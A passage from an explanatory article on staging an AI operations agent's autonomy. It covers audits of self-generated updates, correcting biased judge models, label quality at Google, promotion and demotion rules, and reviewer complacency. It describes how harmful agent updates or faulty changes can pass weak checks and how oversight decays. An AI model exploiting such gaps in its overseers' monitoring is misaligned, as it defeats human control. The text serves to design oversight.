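Neither method shows what the new version's actions do to the live system, so the shop still needs a fresh canary in which the new version handles a small share of tasks. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research agent side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one, which also kept updates from interrupting agents mid-task.

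The agent's record gradually loses value as the systems around it change, even if the agent stays the same. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of using AI in Google's production systems. Two years of good decisions about the shop's old checkout are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new one.

### Evidence-governed updates

Some agents also propose changes to their own prompts, memory and tools. If an agent proposes a new version every day and the firm tests each one, a bad version will eventually pass by chance. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure for deciding which versions to keep:

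1. The firm freezes the candidate so that neither people nor the agent can alter it during testing.
2. It audits the candidate on fresh cases that played no part in its development. The candidate must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one main goal, stay within a set margin on every protected ability, and pass fixed checks, such as limits on permissions.
3. It runs the candidate as a canary with limited traffic, tools or permissions, and with stopping rules that it has chosen in advance.
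4. It commits to the candidate if the canary succeeds, and otherwise restores the current version.

For protected abilities, the firm compares the candidate with a fixed reference version instead of the current one. Otherwise, 20 updates that each lost one percentage point could lose 20 points in total without any of them failing the audit. Before the firm replaces the reference, it must test the new one against the old one, and it adds any loss it allows to a running total.

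An audit usually needs an automated judge, such as a language model that scores the agent's answers. The judge may overrate a candidate for its writing style. Lonkar therefore uses a more reliable procedure, such as a human panel, to score a separate sample. The firm uses those scores to make a cautious estimate of how much too high the judge's scores are, then subtracts that amount from the candidate's score.

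To deal with repeated testing, Lonkar divides an overall 5% risk of accepting a bad candidate among all the candidates that the firm will ever test. If each candidate faces R comparisons, the allowed error for each comparison of candidate number j is

3 × 0.05 / (π² × j² × R)

The firm uses this allowance twice, once for the audit and once for the check on the judge. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the allowances add up to exactly 5%, even if the series of candidates never ends. With three comparisons, the allowance is about 0.5% for the first candidate and 0.005% for the tenth. The firm can't reset the count after a rejection.

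The procedure needs a lot of data. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a candidate clears the required margin by 0.1. To be nearly certain of accepting it, the firm needs 84,564 observations per comparison for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. These figures are cautious, so fewer may be enough in practice, but an agent that does ten tasks a day would take 23 years to produce even the smaller number.

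Lonkar tested the statistics in simulations with ten candidates per run, each with an even chance of being harmful. In one setting, the judge overrated every candidate by 0.25. Without the correction for generosity, the audit accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. About three runs should have had no harmful candidates (3,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.9), so the uncorrected audit probably accepted a harmful candidate in every run that had one.

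With the correction, the audit accepted no harmful candidates. But with only 5,000 observations per sample, it failed to accept 24% to 47% of the good candidates, depending on how generous the judge was. With 20,000 per sample, it accepted all the good ones.

The correction works only if the human panel sees cases like those in the audit. In another simulation, the judge seemed to overrate candidates by 0.05 in the panel's sample but overrated them by 0.25 in the audit. The corrected audit then accepted harmful candidates in all 3,000 runs.

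Lonkar hasn't tested the procedure on a real agent. The procedure also compares average scores, which rare disasters barely change. A fault that affects 1 checkout in 100,000 changes the average by 0.00001. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting this fault would take trillions of observations. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such events. For the shop, one limit might be that no checkout can ever have two charges. The procedure therefore seems most useful to a large firm that wants to stop its agent from slowly getting worse at common tasks.

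### Google's evaluation data

Google has enough incidents to test its agents on large samples, but it needs to know the right response to each one. It calls these responses "labels" and grades them gold, silver or bronze. Human experts verify the gold labels. A program produces the silver labels, and Google uses the gold labels to measure how reliable they are and sets a minimum quality for them. Bronze labels also come from a program, which uses rules of thumb.

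The grades matter because a wrong label can cause an agent's failure to be counted as a success, or the reverse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish true precision, the share of the agent's chosen actions that are right, from observed precision, the share that match the labels.

Suppose an agent chooses the right action in 900 of 1,000 incidents. In 60 of the other 100, the labelling program makes the same mistake as the agent, perhaps because both attribute the incident to the latest release, so it labels the wrong action as correct. The observed precision is then 96%, although the true precision is 90%. A firm that relied on the labels would expect 40 wrong actions per 1,000 incidents but get 100.

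Labeling errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the agent is right in 980 of 1,000 incidents but the program mislabels 50 of those 980, and the agent's 20 mistakes don't match the labels, the observed precision is 93% instead of 98%. The firm might then keep a good agent waiting for approval unnecessarily.

Gold labels let the firm correct such figures. In the first example, experts might check 160 of the 960 apparent successes and find 10 mistakes. This suggests about 60 mistakes among the 960, which brings the estimate back to 90%. Google chooses a varied sample of incidents for experts to review, so that unusual ones aren't left out.

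To get gold labels without much extra work, Google's incident software suggests what the engineer did to end an incident, and she accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This is sensible, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, and the software's mistake would then become a gold label.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that an agent moves from needing approval to acting alone after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on the gold data. They don't publish the required success rate, the number of cases or how long the agent must sustain that rate. Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a result, so it doesn't set a high enough standard by itself. An agent that was right in 600 of 1,000 cases would do significantly better than a coin toss, but it would be wrong too often to be allowed to restart servers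 without approval.

### A promotion rule for the shop's agent

The shop can set its own numbers. Suppose its agent makes about ten changes a day to time limits outside the payment service, and the shop will tolerate an incident in at most 1 of 200 changes. By the rule of three, the agent needs to make 600 changes without an incident to show that it meets this standard. Even an agent that causes an incident once in 1,000 changes has only a 55% chance of doing that.

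If the shop instead allows one incident in 950 changes, the upper bound is still 0.5%, and the same agent's chance of promotion rises to 75%. The shop has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it starts with the 600-change test and extends it to 950 whenever there is one incident, it will promote an agent whose true incident rate is exactly 1 in 200 about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

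| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose changes that the shop doesn't carry out | No harmful proposals in 100 real cases |
| Approval | Make a change after an engineer agrees | At most one failure in 950 proposals, then a 30-day wait for slow faults |
| Unread release | Release changes through the tests and canary without a reader | None, but engineers read a random 5% afterwards |

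During the approval stage, a harmful proposal counts as a failure even if the engineer rejects it. The shop keeps a separate record for each type of change, so 950 good changes to time limits don't earn the agent any freedom to edit the database.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a similar approach from research on self-driving vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping. A small early deployment limits the risk, and safe operation at that scale supports more confident predictions of future safety.

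Demotion should be faster than promotion. If the shop demotes a good agent by mistake, an engineer has to approve ten changes a day for a while. If it keeps a bad one, customers suffer. The shop could use these rules:

- If a change costs customers money or data, the agent immediately loses permission to make changes of that type and any others that could share the fault.
- After two ordinary incidents within 950 changes, the agent goes back to approval.
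- A new model, prompt or tool also sends the agent back to approval, once it has passed a replay of past cases and a period in shadow mode. It can return to unread release after 300 clean changes.

The 300 in the last rule is a judgement. 300 clean changes show only that the incident rate is below 1%, so the shop relies on the old record, the replay and shadow mode for the rest of the evidence. An agent with a true incident rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 25% chance of two or more incidents in any given 950 changes, so the second rule will sometimes demote a good agent.

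Under these rules, the payment fix would have gone to an engineer, because the agent had no track record with payment changes. After discovering the double charges, the shop would also have stopped the agent from adding retries elsewhere, such as to the program that orders goods from suppliers, where a lost confirmation could lead to a second delivery.

The agent's record alone could not realistically justify releasing its payment changes without anyone reading them first. If the shop can tolerate at most one harmful payment change in 100,000, the agent needs to make 300,000 payment changes without a harmful one, which would take 82 years at ten a day. The shop would need other evidence, such as a payment system that rejects any second charge for the same order.

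### When people stop checking

A good track record can make reviewers less careful, even though the record depends on their checks. An engineer who has approved 900 harmless changes may barely look at the next one, even if she reviews only ten a day.

If an agent's track record counts only the faults that engineers notice, less careful checking makes the record look better. Suppose 1% of the agent's changes are faulty and engineers notice 80% of the faults. The recorded failure rate is 0.8%. If the engineers become less attentive and notice only 20%, it falls to 0.2%. The agent seems four times as reliable, and the firm may take this as a reason to check even less.

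The shop can measure its reviewers' attention by mixing deliberately faulty changes, whose release is blocked, into the approval queue. If a reviewer catches all 20, the upper bound on her miss rate is 14%. If she starts missing them, the shop should stop counting her approvals towards promotion. Planted changes take some of her time, and they need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or she will learn to recognise them.

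Demoting an agent also assumes that people can take the work back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when they don't scale, and want engineers to design the agents' safety limits instead. That may be right for routine work, but an engineer who hasn't handled an incident for two years may struggle to judge whether an agent's proposal is safe.

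Adams and colleagues raise a related concern that automating code review reduces how much engineers learn about each other's code. They think this loss is acceptable at Meta so far, because the diffs that RADAR reviews differ from those people usually read, but that this may change as automation expands. The shop could have its engineers handle a few of the agent's tasks each month. This would slow some repairs, but the engineers would be better prepared to take over if the agent is demoted.
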